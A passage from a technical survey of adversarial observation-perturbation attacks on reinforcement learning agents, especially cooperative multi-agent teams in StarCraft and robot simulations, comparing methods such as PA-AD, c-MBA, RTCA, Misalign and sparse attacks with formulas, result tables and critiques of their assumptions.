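2. The actor searches the permitted states s̃ for the one that puts the target furthest ahead of the alternatives. It maximises π(â | s̃) − max π(a | s̃), where the maximum runs over all actions a other than â, and π comes from a softmax of the victim's Q-values.
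3. The victim sees s̃ and acts, and the environment moves on from s.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

The quantity in step 2 is positive when the victim takes the target action and negative when it takes another. The director's reward in step 4 depends on the action the victim actually takes, so if the director chooses a target the attack cannot induce, it is rewarded only for whatever the victim does instead. The director can therefore learn to avoid such targets without a separate penalty on distance.

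When a victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the attacker can only shift the probabilities, so the director needs a different kind of target. It outputs a direction, which is a list of numbers, one per action, that sum to zero. For example, (−1, 0, 1) moves probability from the first action to the third. The actor then pushes the policy as far as it can in that direction, in keeping with Sun and colleagues' theorem about the outermost boundary. When actions are continuous, the director outputs a target action, such as a set of torques, and the actor brings the victim's action as close to it as possible.

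The main benefit of choosing the action first is a smaller search space. Atari games have at most 18 actions, but an attacker that learns the perturbation directly has to output a whole image. The reduction is smaller in StarCraft but still considerable, since an agent on 2s3z has 96 features and 11 actions. In their study of robustness, Li and colleagues also give this lower dimension as PA-AD's advantage over methods that learn the perturbation directly.

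MinMax, the attack on teams with safety limits, has the same two stages but uses a critic to choose the target actions. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't need to train a director, but the critic's errors and short-sightedness carry over to the attack.

### What the optimality result assumes

Sun and colleagues prove that PA-AD has what they call an optimal formulation, meaning that an optimal director policy produces an optimal attack. If the victim always takes its highest-valued action, its observation affects the environment only through that action. So if the best attack makes the victim take action a in state s, some permitted perturbation must induce a, and an actor that solves its problem exactly will find one when the director chooses a. The attacker can therefore search over actions instead of perturbations without weakening the attack.

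The theorem applies to any fixed victim and any budget, but it has conditions:

- The attacker knows the victim's network, because the actor needs to compute what the victim would do on seeing s̃. PA-AD can also attack an unknown victim through a substitute network, but without the guarantee.
- The actor finds the best perturbation. In most of their experiments Sun and colleagues used a single FGSM step, which can miss a reachable action.
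- The director finds its optimal policy. Deep reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this in large environments, as they acknowledge.

For victims that act at random, the actor's exact problem is also too hard to solve directly. Sun and colleagues replace it with a weighted sum that rewards changing the policy by a large amount and in roughly the right direction. The weight made little difference in their tests. In Pong, values from 0.2 to 5 all left the agent with a score between −18 and −20.

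The approximations can still work very well. In MountainCar, a simple task in which the lowest possible reward is −200, PA-AD reduced the agent's reward to −199.45. SA-RL, Sun and colleagues' name for training an attacker to output the perturbation directly, reduced it only to −128 after the same number of training steps. SA-RL also has an optimal formulation, so its failure shows how little the theorem guarantees about the result of a real training run.

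The theorem also assumes that the victim responds only to its current observation, which matters for teams because QMIX agents have memory. Two perturbations may both make an agent retreat now, while one of them also changes its memory so that it retreats again three steps later. The actor selects perturbations only by their effect on the current action, so it has no basis for choosing between the two. A search over actions can therefore miss the best attack even if the director and the actor both work perfectly.

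### What PA-AD achieved against single agents

The table gives the average scores of Q-learning agents in four Atari games, with budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001. In the column "Lowest Q-value", the attacker always aims for the action the victim values least.

| Game | No attack | Untargeted FGSM | Lowest Q-value | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
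| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |

PA-AD found a worst case in Pong by reducing the agents' score to −21, the lowest possible. SA-RL hardly harmed the agents, although its attackers trained for just as long. Sun and colleagues tested such agents in seven games, and in six of them aiming for the lowest Q-value did less harm than untargeted FGSM. A target therefore helps only if the attack can reach it and it leads to a lower return, and a fixed rule based on Q-values ensures neither.

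PA-AD's lead over SA-RL was smaller in simulated robot tasks, where observations have between 11 and 111 features. In HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more harm, reducing the agent's average reward to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD. But in Ant, which has the most features, PA-AD did far more harm, reducing the average reward to −2,580, compared with −872 under SA-RL. These results fit the explanation that PA-AD gains most when the observation is much larger than the set of actions.

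### What the training costs

An FGSM attack needs one gradient per step and no training, whereas PA-AD must train a new director for each victim. In the Atari games, Sun and colleagues trained each attacker for 5 million frames against Q-learning agents and 10 million against agents of another type. In the robot tasks, training took 2 million steps and about 1.4 hours for the three smaller robots, and 5 million steps and 3.8 hours for Ant, compared with 4.9 hours for SA-RL on Ant.

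These times are for single runs, which may fail. For the robot tasks, Sun and colleagues trained 50 attackers with different settings and reported the strongest. At 1.46 hours each, 50 runs on the Walker task take about 73 hours. In a larger search on the same task, they tried 216 combinations of settings. About 10% of the PA-AD attackers cut the agent's reward from 4,472 to between 500 and 1,000, and another 10% to between 1,000 and 2,000. Only one SA-RL attacker cut the reward below 2,000, and most left it at 4,000 or more.

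PA-AD is thus much easier to train than SA-RL, but someone who tried it once on Walker with arbitrary settings would probably have missed the strongest attacks. Poor settings can make a learned attack weak, just as a poor loss can make FGSM weak.

### PA-AD against QMIX teams

Guo and colleagues extended PA-AD to teams in their 2023 study of QMIX. They perturbed every agent at every step and used a second QMIX network as the director, which chooses a target action for each agent. The actor then takes an FGSM step that makes each agent's target action more probable and its original action less probable. Lowering the original action's probability works like an untargeted attack, so an agent may still change its action even if the perturbation can't make it take the target action.

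The table gives the average rewards of ordinary QMIX teams on four small StarCraft maps. ATLA, the team counterpart of SA-RL, is a set of trained attackers that output the perturbations directly. The budget was 0.05 on 2s3z and 0.2 on the other maps.

| Map | No attack | FGSM | ATLA | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 20.0 | 2.37 | 3.73 | 2.36 |
| 3m | 19.8 | 4.80 | 17.59 | 2.30 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 20.0 | 7.87 | 18.41 | 5.13 |
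| 2s3z | 20.0 | 12.24 | 19.38 | 13.72 |

ATLA did little harm on three of the four maps. Guo and colleagues had trouble training it because it has to produce a full perturbation for every agent, and they report exploding gradients. PA-AD avoided this problem. On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, PA-AD and FGSM both reduced the win rate to zero, but PA-AD clearly reduced the reward more.

On 2s3z, FGSM reduced the team's reward more than PA-AD did, although the team won 5% of battles under FGSM and 2% under PA-AD, a difference of perhaps one or two battles. Against victims without memory, an optimal director with an exact actor would reduce reward at least as much as FGSM, so the learned attack fell short of that optimum. The smaller budget probably made fewer target actions reachable, and a single gradient step may have missed some of the reachable ones. Guo and colleagues also alternated between training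 the director and training the team to resist it, so the director may not have found the best attack on an ordinary team.

FGSM on all five agents left a reward of 12.24, while Lin and colleagues' attack on one agent left 9.4. The comparison is rough because the teams and the kinds of perturbation differ, but a well-chosen action by one agent may well do more harm than five errors chosen only because they were easy to cause.

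The director is a QMIX network, so when it attacks several agents at once, it also can't exactly represent a task in which the best target action for one victim depends on the target action for another.

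## Making the perturbations of several agents work together

Suppose two robots carry a level tray, one at each end. A glass on the tray slides off if the heights of the ends differ by more than 10 cm, and an attacker can make each robot raise or lower its end by up to 6 cm. If both robots lower their ends by 6 cm, the tray stays level and the glass stays on it. The glass falls if one robot lowers its end by 6 cm while the other raises its end by 6 cm, because the ends are then 12 cm apart in height. The right perturbation for one robot therefore depends on what the other one does.

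To coordinate victims in this way, an attacker needs a quantity that depends on all of them together. Researchers have used a prediction of the next state, an estimate of the value of joint actions, and the similarity between the agents' observations. None of these is the team return, so an attacker can optimise any of them perfectly and still miss the worst case.

### Steering the team towards a failure state

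Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, propose an attack called c-MBA, which they later presented at a 2023 data mining conference. The attacker first trains a neural network f to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action. If agent i takes the action aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ + δᵢ) on seeing its perturbed observation, the attacker then solves the following problem at every time step:

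minimise d(ŝ, s_fail), where ŝ = f(s, a₁, …, aₙ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every victim i and δᵢ = 0 for every other agent

Here s_fail is a state in which the team does badly, and d is the distance between two states. The perturbed observations must also stay within the range of valid values. The attacker runs PGD on all the victims' perturbations at once, and the gradient for victim i is

∂d/∂δᵢ = (∂μᵢ/∂oᵢ)ᵀ · (∂f/∂aᵢ)ᵀ · ∂d/∂ŝ

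The last two factors depend on the whole joint action, so each PGD step accounts for how far the search has already moved the other victims. The network f receives the real state, so c-MBA avoids SAJA's mistake of treating the perturbed state as real.

In the tray example, the failure state could have the left end at 90 cm and the right end at 110 cm. The squared distance to this state is (h₁ − 90)² + (h₂ − 110)², where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the left and right ends. Minimizing it by gradient descent pushes the left end down and the right end up, and the glass falls. A state with the right end low would work equally well. By choosing one of the two states, the attacker determines which robot should lower its end and which should raise it.

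The search starts by shifting every feature of every victim by the full budget, up or down at random. Two similar victims usually start from different perturbations, which helps the search avoid the kind of saddle point that trapped the gradient search in the earlier two-agent game. The search still ends wherever small changes no longer reduce the distance to the failure state. Pham and colleagues claim only that it finds such a stationary point, and other perturbations may bring the team closer.

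They also remark that an attacker that chooses its victims in advance can attack each one independently. This works for the tray, because each robot moves only its own end and the squared distance is a sum of one term per end. It doesn't work in general. For example, two legs of the same robot both affect how its body tilts, so the best push for one leg depends on the push applied to the other.

### Finding a failure state

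Pham and colleagues first chose the failure states by hand. For a two-legged walker, they set the body's height to zero, because the episode ends when the robot falls. For the half-cheetah and the four-legged Ant, which should run as fast as possible, they set the speed to zero.

A state like this can be bad for the team and still be a poor target. If the attacker in the tray example chose "both ends on the floor" as the failure state, the search would lower both ends by 6 cm. The tray would need 17 steps to reach the floor, although the glass could have fallen after one. Zero speed isn't the worst outcome for a half-cheetah either, since Sun and colleagues' attacks brought its reward well below zero.

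The second method takes the failure state from the transitions the attacker has already recorded to train f. It finds the transition with the lowest reward and uses the state that followed. In the simulated robots, this automatic choice did at least as much harm as the hand-picked one. Pham and colleagues call it a good proxy for the optimal failure state, but they don't prove this. The method ignores everything that happens after the transition, so it may pick a brief stumble from which the team recovers.

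### What c-MBA achieved

For each environment, Pham and colleagues recorded 1 million transitions, some from the trained MADDPG team and some from agents acting at random. The random actions expose f to some joint errors that a well-trained team would never make. This is an advantage over a critic left over from training, although agents acting at random rarely reach the states a good team usually visits.

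With one victim in Ant and ε = 0.05, c-MBA's average cut in the team's reward was 66% larger than that of a version of Lin and colleagues' two-step attack that finds its perturbations with repeated FGSM steps. It was 503% larger than under Gaussian noise and 806% larger than under uniform noise.

The two-step attack was sometimes a weak baseline. In the half-cheetah with six agents and an ℓ₁ budget of 1, c-MBA reduced the reward by up to 156% more than the two-step attack did, but by only up to 37% more than Gaussian noise did. In the particle environment, the two-step attack's policy for choosing harmful actions never learned to lower the reward much.

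Attacks on one victim can't show whether c-MBA coordinates several. With two victims in Ant and ε = 0.025, its cuts were 68%, 522% and 713% larger than those of the same three baselines. These margins are about the same as with one victim, where there is nothing to coordinate, though the budgets differ. In the particle environment, c-MBA did only slightly better than noise with two victims and much better with three. Coordination could explain the improvement, but so could the fact that with three victims, no unattacked agent was left to make up for the errors. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing c-MBA with the same attack run on each victim separately, and Pham and colleagues don't report such a test.

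The attack worked even with an inaccurate model. The mean squared error of f in Ant was 1.24 before training. It fell to 0.33 after 100 passes over 1 million transitions, but only to 0.79 after a single pass over 200,000. Attacks with the two trained networks did comparable harm. Again there was only one victim, so the result doesn't show whether a rough model can predict how several errors combine.

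### Letting the search choose the victims

If the attacker may perturb only some of the agents, it also has to choose which. Pham and colleagues give each agent a variable that is 1 for a victim and 0 otherwise. Because binary variables have no gradient, they are replaced with weights between 0 and 1 that a second network W computes from the state. Agent i then receives the perturbation Wᵢ(s) · δᵢ. Gradient steps adjust the weights and the perturbations together, and at the end the attacker keeps the agents with the largest weights.

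The softmax weights add up to 1, so with four equally weighted agents the search tests each perturbation at a quarter of its strength, but the attacker then applies the chosen ones at full strength. Pham and colleagues also ran the ordinary attack again on the chosen victims, which did at least as much harm.

In the six-agent half-cheetah with ε = 0.05, the learned choice of victims cut the reward by 33% more than a fixed choice, 80% more than a random choice and 35% more than a greedy choice. The greedy attacker tried every group of victims at each step and kept the one that came closest to the failure state. In Ant, the learned choice beat the greedy choice by up to 486%.

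The greedy attacker's poor results are a problem for c-MBA because they show that the team's distance to the failure state after one step is an unreliable guide to how much return it loses over an episode. The greedy attacker tries every group of victims, so it should bring the team at least as close to the failure state at the next step as c-MBA, which chooses one group from approximate weights. Yet in most cases it did less harm than an attacker that kept attacking the best fixed victims.

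### Searching for joint actions without a gradient

*Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) introduces RTCA (robustness testing on critical agents), an attack designed for discrete actions that chooses the victims' actions before it looks for perturbations. At each time step, it searches for the M victims and M actions that together give the lowest estimated joint action-value Q(s, u), while the other agents keep their own actions.

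The search uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. A candidate is a list of 2M numbers that gives the victims and their actions. The attacker starts with 400 random candidates and produces new ones with the formula

new candidate = D₁ + 0.5 · (D₂ − D₃)

where D₁, D₂ and D₃ are three different candidates drawn at random. After mixing some of the new numbers with old ones, the attacker keeps whichever candidate has the lower estimated value. The method needs only the outputs of the value function, so it also works when there is no usable gradient.

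Differential evolution's arithmetic doesn't suit this problem very well, because the agent and action numbers are only labels. For example, combining "agent 2 takes action 7", "agent 6 takes action 9" and "agent 4 takes action 5" gives "agent 3 takes action 9", but agent 3 isn't halfway between agents 2 and 4 in any useful sense. The method therefore probably works here much like a random search that keeps its best results.

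When there are few victims, an attacker can check every combination of victims and actions. On the StarCraft map 3s5z, eight agents have up to 14 actions each. With one victim there are at most 8 × 14 = 112 combinations, fewer than the initial population of 400. With two there are at most 28 × 14² = 5,488, which an attacker could still check one by one. With all eight agents as victims, there are up to 14⁸, or about 1.5 billion.

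The attacker also needs a value function that is accurate for bad joint actions. Zhou and Liu train a new one with Sarsa while the team's policies stay frozen and the agents sometimes act at random. Its network takes the state and the joint action as input, without QMIX's monotonicity constraint, so it can in principle represent two errors that cancel each other. But it still has to learn about such joint errors from random actions, which rarely produce any particular one.

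Finally, RTCA perturbs each victim's observation with one FGSM step, as in the team version of PA-AD. The search for target actions doesn't account for the perturbation budget. If a perturbation within that budget can't induce the chosen action, RTCA doesn't search for a joint action that it can induce, whereas PA-AD's director can learn to avoid such targets.

### What RTCA achieved

The table gives the average rewards of QMIX teams over 32 battles with a budget of 0.1. Without an attack, the teams earned between 19.5 and 19.7. RTCA chose its victims at every step, while the other attacks received random ones.

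| Map | Victims | FGSM | PGD | PA-AD | RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 1 | 19.25 | 18.98 | 18.18 | 18.86 |
| 8m | 2 | 15.57 | 16.22 | 16.05 | 14.20 |
| 2s3z | 1 | 17.87 | 17.97 | 19.08 | 16.93 |
| 2s3z | 2 | 13.29 | 13.76 | 14.27 | 13.75 |
| 3s5z | 1 | 17.92 | 18.01 | 18.19 | 16.35 |
| 3s5z | 2 | 13.83 | 15.02 | 13.23 | 12.70 |
| 3s6z | 1 | 18.11 | 17.32 | 17.15 | 16.48 |
| 3s6z | 2 | 13.15 | 13.78 | 14.08 | 13.40 |

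Zhou and Liu also attacked teams trained with value decomposition networks (VDN), which estimate the team's value as the sum of the agents' own values. Across both kinds of team, RTCA left the team with the lowest reward in 8 of 14 comparisons. The standard error of most averages is around half a point, so many of the differences in the table could be due to chance. RTCA's clearest success was against the VDN team on 3s5z, which, with one victim, won 42% of its battles under FGSM and 6% under RTCA.

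These comparisons don't show where RTCA's advantage comes from, because RTCA chooses both the victims and their actions. Tests with different value functions give a better idea. When Zhou and Liu replaced VDN's value estimate with the Sarsa estimate, the reward under attack fell by a further 2.0 points on average with one victim and 2.3 with two. A single victim has nobody to coordinate with, so most of the gain must come from better estimates of how harmful each action is.

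Replacing the estimate made almost no difference for QMIX teams, with an average gain of 0.2 points with one victim and 0.1 with two. Either errors that cancel each other matter little with two victims on these maps, or the Sarsa network didn't learn about them.

A more thorough search didn't help much either. On 3s5z with two QMIX victims, the reward under attack was 12.49 with a population of 10, 12.70 with 400 and 12.94 with 1,000. The value estimate and the perturbations probably limit the attack more than the search does.

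With more victims, choosing them matters less and choosing their joint action matters more. The next table compares RTCA with PA-AD on 3s5z.

| Victims (of 8 agents) | QMIX, PA-AD | QMIX, RTCA | VDN, PA-AD | VDN, RTCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.58 | 10.26 | 8.29 | 7.57 |
| 6 | 8.37 | 9.14 | 6.00 | 6.76 |
| 8 | 8.26 | 9.13 | 4.86 | 6.02 |

When every agent was attacked, PA-AD harmed both teams more than RTCA did, by several times the standard errors of about 0.2. The teams lost their battles under both attacks, but RTCA clearly missed the worst case. It may have failed to find the worst of the 1.5 billion joint actions, or chosen target actions that FGSM couldn't induce. Its value function also assumes that the attack stops after the current step, whereas PA-AD's director learns from whole episodes under attack.

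### Making agents disagree about what they see

Misalign, the black-box attack by Andam and colleagues, uses neither rewards nor actions. It relies on the overlap between observations. When two agents see the same enemy, one agent's observation helps to predict the other's. The attacker records observations and trains a network g to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of all the others, o₋ᵢ. The average prediction error is

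L(o) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖g(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

During the attack, g stays fixed and the attacker uses ten steps of PGD to search for the perturbations within the budget that raise this error the most. Changing one agent's observation changes its own error and the predictions for its teammates, so the loss links all the victims. The aim is to make the agents act on conflicting pictures of the same situation. In StarCraft, for example, agents often fire together at the weakest enemy, but they may split their fire if each sees a different enemy as the weakest.

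The tray example shows why this can work. Suppose both robots see the height of the tray and correct any deviation from 100 cm. Each observation can be predicted exactly from the other, so perturbing them by δ₁ and δ₂ gives a prediction error of (δ₁ − δ₂)². This error is largest when one robot sees the tray too high and the other too low. The first then lowers its end, the second raises its own, and the glass falls. The attacker finds this worst case without knowing anything about the robots' policies or the glass.

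But a team can do worse when its members make the same mistake than when they disagree. Suppose the tray holds a vase fixed to its middle instead of the glass, and the vase is due to pass 5 cm beneath a lamp. The vase hits the lamp only if the middle of the tray rises by 5 cm, so both robots have to raise their ends. The worst attack shows both robots the same false height. Its prediction error is zero, the lowest possible value, so Misalign would never choose it. In StarCraft, too, a team whose members all fire at the same wrong target may do worse than a team that splits its fire. Andam and colleagues offer disagreement as an intuition and don't prove that it leads to the lowest return.

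### Perturbations at right angles

The second attack, Hadamard, is for an attacker who can add perturbations but can't read the observations. It pushes any two agents in perpendicular directions. Opposite directions would create more disagreement between two agents, but an attacker can't push three agents in directions that are all opposite to one another.

A Hadamard matrix contains only +1 and −1, and any two of its rows are perpendicular. With four features, the rows are

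(+1, +1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1, −1), (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1)

The attacker multiplies the matrix by ε and gives each agent a different row, so every perturbed feature moves by the full budget. Any two agents' perturbations are the same on half of these features and opposite on the other half. The construction that Andam and colleagues use requires the number of perturbed features to be a power of two, so the attacker leaves the rest unchanged. With 105 features, as on the map 10m_vs_11m, it changes 64 and leaves 41.

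Random signs give nearly the same result when there are many features. The overlap between two random patterns, on a scale from −1 to 1, is typically about 0.26 in magnitude for 15 features and 0.06 for 285. Hadamard should therefore beat random noise mainly when observations have few features.

### How Misalign and Hadamard compare with stronger attackers

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks. Ten come from Level-Based Foraging, where agents on a grid collect food, and six from a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves. The other six are StarCraft battles with 5 to 27 agents. Most of the teams learned with MAPPO, a method where agents with separate policies share a centralised critic during training. The comparison included an imitation attack, which also needs a record of the agents' actions.

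In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, Misalign or Hadamard did at least as much harm as the imitation attack. In all but one of the warehouse tasks, at least one of them came close to the imitation attack. In StarCraft, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets on five of the six maps. Hadamard did better than Misalign in the foraging tasks where agents see only part of the grid, probably because the agents' observations overlap too little for g to predict well.

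Hadamard often did little better than random noise in StarCraft, where agents have between 82 and 285 features. In foraging, where they have only 15 or 18, it beat random noise more often. This fits the argument about random signs, but the warehouse results don't, because Hadamard consistently beat random noise there even though the robots have between 71 and 351 features.

On 10m_vs_11m and on a battle between two Zerg armies, Misalign, whose attacker has seen only observations, came very close to a white-box attack with full access to the policies. That white-box attack is far from the strongest possible, because it is an ordinary untargeted attack on each agent separately and ignores what the other agents do and whether the new action is harmful. Misalign can therefore match it and still leave the team performing far better than its worst case.

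Misalign often needed observations from only 1,000 steps, and recording up to 100,000 brought no consistent improvement. Andam and colleagues also use the network g to choose victims. They select the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from the others', on the theory that these observations contain the information the team shares. Choosing Hadamard's victims this way instead of at random lowered the return by an additional 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 in the warehouse and in StarCraft. On some tasks and budgets, though, the random choice did more harm.

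An attack can also delay a team without stopping it. The next table shows by what percentage Misalign lengthened foraging episodes. In the cooperative tasks, all agents must pick up a piece of food together.

| Task | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 grid, full view | 6 | 52 | 193 | 286 |
| 8×8 grid, full view, cooperative | 11 | 104 | 227 | 227 |
| 8×8 grid, view of 2 squares, cooperative | 10 | 139 | 171 | 171 |
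| 8×8 grid, view of 1 square | 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 10×10 grid, view of 1 square | −6 | 2 | 17 | 23 |

At a budget of 0.2, the cooperative teams on the small grid needed more than twice as long. The last two values in both of their rows are identical, probably because the episodes had reached their time limit. Agents that see only one square around them lost little time. If the return doesn't discount later rewards, a team that collects all the food late earns as much as one that collects it early, so the return wouldn't reflect the delay.

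### Cutting the links between two groups

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attack the influence that agents have on one another. They divide the team at random into two groups and measure this influence by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If a₁ and a₂ are the actions of the two groups, o₁′ the first group's next observations and τ the agents' shared history, then

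I(o₁′, a₁; a₂ | τ) = I(o₁′; a₂ | a₁, τ) + I(a₁; a₂ | τ)

The first term on the right measures how much the second group's actions affect what the first group sees. The second measures how closely the two groups' actions are related.

The attacker reduces each term separately. To reduce the first, it estimates how much information each feature of an observation carries about the other group's actions and sets the highest-scoring features to zero. In StarCraft, these were the features that show the other group's units, so the two groups can no longer see each other. To reduce the second term, the attacker sometimes replaces the actions of agents in the first group with the ones it estimates are least connected to the second group. On the two maps that Lee and colleagues examined, the replacement actions made the agents retreat from the fight.

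The next table shows the percentage of battles that ordinary QMIX teams won. Wolfpack is an earlier attack that replaces the actions of several agents in turn. The last column has no attacker, but one randomly chosen unit does nothing for the whole battle.

| Map | No attack | FGSM | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 96.0 | 76.3 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
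| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2 | 67.8 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 2s3z | 97.6 | 58.3 | 39.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 8m | 92.8 | 75.7 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 98.8 | 81.7 | 52.7 | 18.8 | 80.8 |
| MMM | 98.6 | 83.3 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 |

The comparison with FGSM is very uneven. FGSM changes one random agent's observation by at most 0.1 per feature. The interaction-breaking attack erases whole features for both groups and also controls actions. On 8m, when it separates one agent from the other seven, it sets 35 of that agent's 80 features to zero. Outperforming FGSM therefore doesn't show that a small, better coordinated perturbation could do the same harm.

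The last column is more informative. On the first three maps, the first group is a single agent, and the attacker replaces its action at every step. The teams did about as badly when one unit stood still, so broken coordination isn't needed to explain the results on these maps. On 1c3s5z and MMM, which have nine and ten agents, the attack did far more harm than the loss of one unit. On these maps it replaces about one agent's action per step on average, but it can switch between agents and hides the two groups from each other. Lee and colleagues didn't test the two halves of the attack separately on ordinary teams, so it isn't clear which half causes most of the damage.

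Mutual information is also a doubtful measure for finding the worst joint action. It doesn't include the reward, so a link that hardly affects the result counts as much as a vital one. The exact value of the second term, I(a₁; a₂ | τ), is always zero, because each agent chooses its action from its own history, and once all the histories are known, one group's actions give no further information about the other's. The attacker uses a neural network's estimate of this term, which may partly reflect what the network has failed to learn from the histories. The attacker also compares the available actions for one agent at a time, so it doesn't search for the best combination.

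Scoring the features one by one can also miss joint effects. Suppose two agents each choose a side by tossing a coin, and a feature shows whether they chose the same side. Knowing one agent's choice gives no information about the feature, but both choices together determine it. Lee and colleagues' proof for their scores assumes that knowing additional actions can never increase mutual information, which this example contradicts. They found the approximation error negligible, but checked it only on two maps with three agents per team.

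The attack is mainly meant for training. Lee and colleagues trained QMIX teams against it, and these teams won 78% to 92% of their battles under the same attack. On 1c3s5z, they won 99% with one unit disabled. On 8m, the trained marines learned to cover for each other, with a healthier one moving forward to hold the line when another became vulnerable.

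## Which agents to attack, and when

An attacker who can coordinate several victims' errors must still decide whom to attack and when. c-MBA, RTCA and the message attack by Standen and colleagues make this decision at each step without planning later attacks. This can work badly when the attacker can make only a few attacks, because the damage may come late. Teammates also can't react to an error until the next step, when they observe its effects, and their reaction may undo the harm or create a new target.

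### A greedy choice that loses

In an invented example, a soldier and a medic fight a battle that lasts two steps. The attacker can change one agent's action at each step. The team earns 10 without an attack and loses 3 for every shot the soldier misses. If the soldier walks into enemy fire at step 1, the team loses only 1, because the medic heals the soldier at step 2. If the medic doesn't, the soldier dies and the team earns nothing. The table shows the return for each pair of attacks.

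| Step 1 | No attack at step 2 | Soldier misses at step 2 | Medic fails to heal at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Soldier misses | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Soldier walks into fire | 9 | 6 | 0 |

A greedy attacker makes the soldier miss at step 1, because that lowers the team's reward by 3 instead of 1. At step 2 the best remaining attack is a second miss, and the team still earns 4. The best attacker sends the soldier into enemy fire, then stops the medic, and the team earns 0.

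If the attacker has only one attack for the whole battle, the missed shot is the better choice because it leaves 7, while walking into fire leaves 9. The best first attack therefore depends on how many attacks the attacker has left. Reaching the worst case also requires attacking both the soldier and the medic. Attacking only the soldier can get no lower than 4, and attacking only the medic does no harm. Before the first attack, the medic looks like the least important agent on the team.

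### The exact solution

The equation for Ṽ already accounts for later attacks, but it lets the attacker perturb every victim at every step. In *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks for Multiple Agent Systems*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) consider several attackers, each with its own limited budget, who mislead the victims about which state they are in. Each pairing of attacker and victim has its own cost.

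If the budgets have to last for the whole episode, dynamic programming can solve the problem by working backwards from the last step. The state consists of the victims' true states, the states they believe they are in, and each attacker's remaining budget. For each state, the method finds the joint attack that minimizes the expected total reward from then on. In the soldier example, a wounded soldier at step 2 is worth 0 to the team if the attacker has one attack left and 9 if it has none. For an attacker with two attacks, the method finds that wounding the soldier is the best start.

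The second version refills the budgets at every step, so the attackers have nothing to save up. They only have to divide each step's budget among the victims. Let xᵢⱼ be the amount that attacker j spends on victim i, and bⱼ the budget of attacker j. For each combination s of true states, the attackers solve

minimise Σₖ P(x, s, σₖ) · V(σₖ), with Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ for every attacker j and xᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here σₖ runs over every combination of states that the victims might believe they are in, P is the probability that the budget allocation x produces that combination, and V is the expected reward that follows. The lowest value found by the optimisation within a step becomes the value of s, which dynamic programming then uses in the optimisation for the previous step.

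Lu and colleagues assume that the chance of deceiving victim i grows in proportion to the spending until it reaches 1:

P(victim i is deceived) = min( Σⱼ xᵢⱼ / Cᵢⱼ, 1 )

The constant Cᵢⱼ measures how hard it is for attacker j to deceive victim i. In the experiment it grows with the cube of the distance between them.

The experiment had two attackers and two victims, who moved between three locations on a circle for five steps. When each attacker had a single budget for the whole episode, the optimal attack reduced the victims' reward to 51% of what they earned without an attack and 61% of what they earned under a random attack. When budgets were refilled at every step, the figures were 28% and 52%. However, only one attacker had to ration its budget in the first test. The other had a budget of 10 and used 1 per victim per step, which was enough to attack both victims at all five steps.

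Each victim in this model also maximizes its own reward, so the victims' errors can't directly cancel out as they can in a team. The recursion would still work with a shared reward, because it already assigns values to combinations of states.

The number of those combinations makes the method impractical for larger teams. With n victims and S states each, there are Sⁿ combinations of true states and Sⁿ combinations of believed states. The experiment had 3² = 9 of each. Ten victims with ten states each would have ten billion of each, and every combination of true states would need its own optimisation over a sum of ten billion terms. The first version also multiplies the number of states by the number of possible combinations of leftover budgets. Both versions require the exact transition probabilities, which an attacker on a StarCraft team doesn't have.

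### Learning to attack rarely

A year earlier, Hu and Zhang (2022) had replaced the exact calculation with reinforcement learning in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker changes the victims' actions directly. It would ideally minimise the team's reward with at most N changed actions per episode, but they turn this limit into a price. At each step the attacker receives

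−r − λ · (number of changed actions)

where r is the team's reward. A higher λ makes the attacker save its attacks for moments when they do more harm. Hu and Zhang train the attacker with QMIX, even when there is only one victim, because the mixing network can then use the full state during training.

Earlier attacks on single agents followed a timing rule, such as attacking when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. Hu and Zhang give a counterexample in which the agent is rewarded only at the end of the game and earns 50 without interference. A change at point A lowers the best achievable reward to 48, and a change at a later point B lowers it to 49, so the rule favours A. But a change at A takes the agent off the path to B, where a change followed by one more would lead to a reward of −100.

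The next table shows how often QMIX teams won when one fixed agent was the victim, with the average number of attacked steps per battle in brackets. "Timing rule" is the rule just described. "Learned timing" learns when to attack but always uses the victim's lowest-valued action. The last column is Hu and Zhang's attack, which learns both the timing and the action. They trained it five times and reported three runs, leaving out those with the highest and lowest win rates. The table gives the middle of the three.

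| Map | No attack | Timing rule | Learned timing | Learned timing and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 97.2% | 26.7% (16) | 0.0% (4) | 0.0% (4) |
| 8m | 87.9% | 24.1% (8) | 0.6% (6) | 0.2% (7) |
| 1c3s5z | 99.5% | 45.7% (6) | 2.5% (5) | 0.0% (4) |
| 2s3z | 97.5% | 50.8% (13) | 22.1% (33) | 0.5% (11) |
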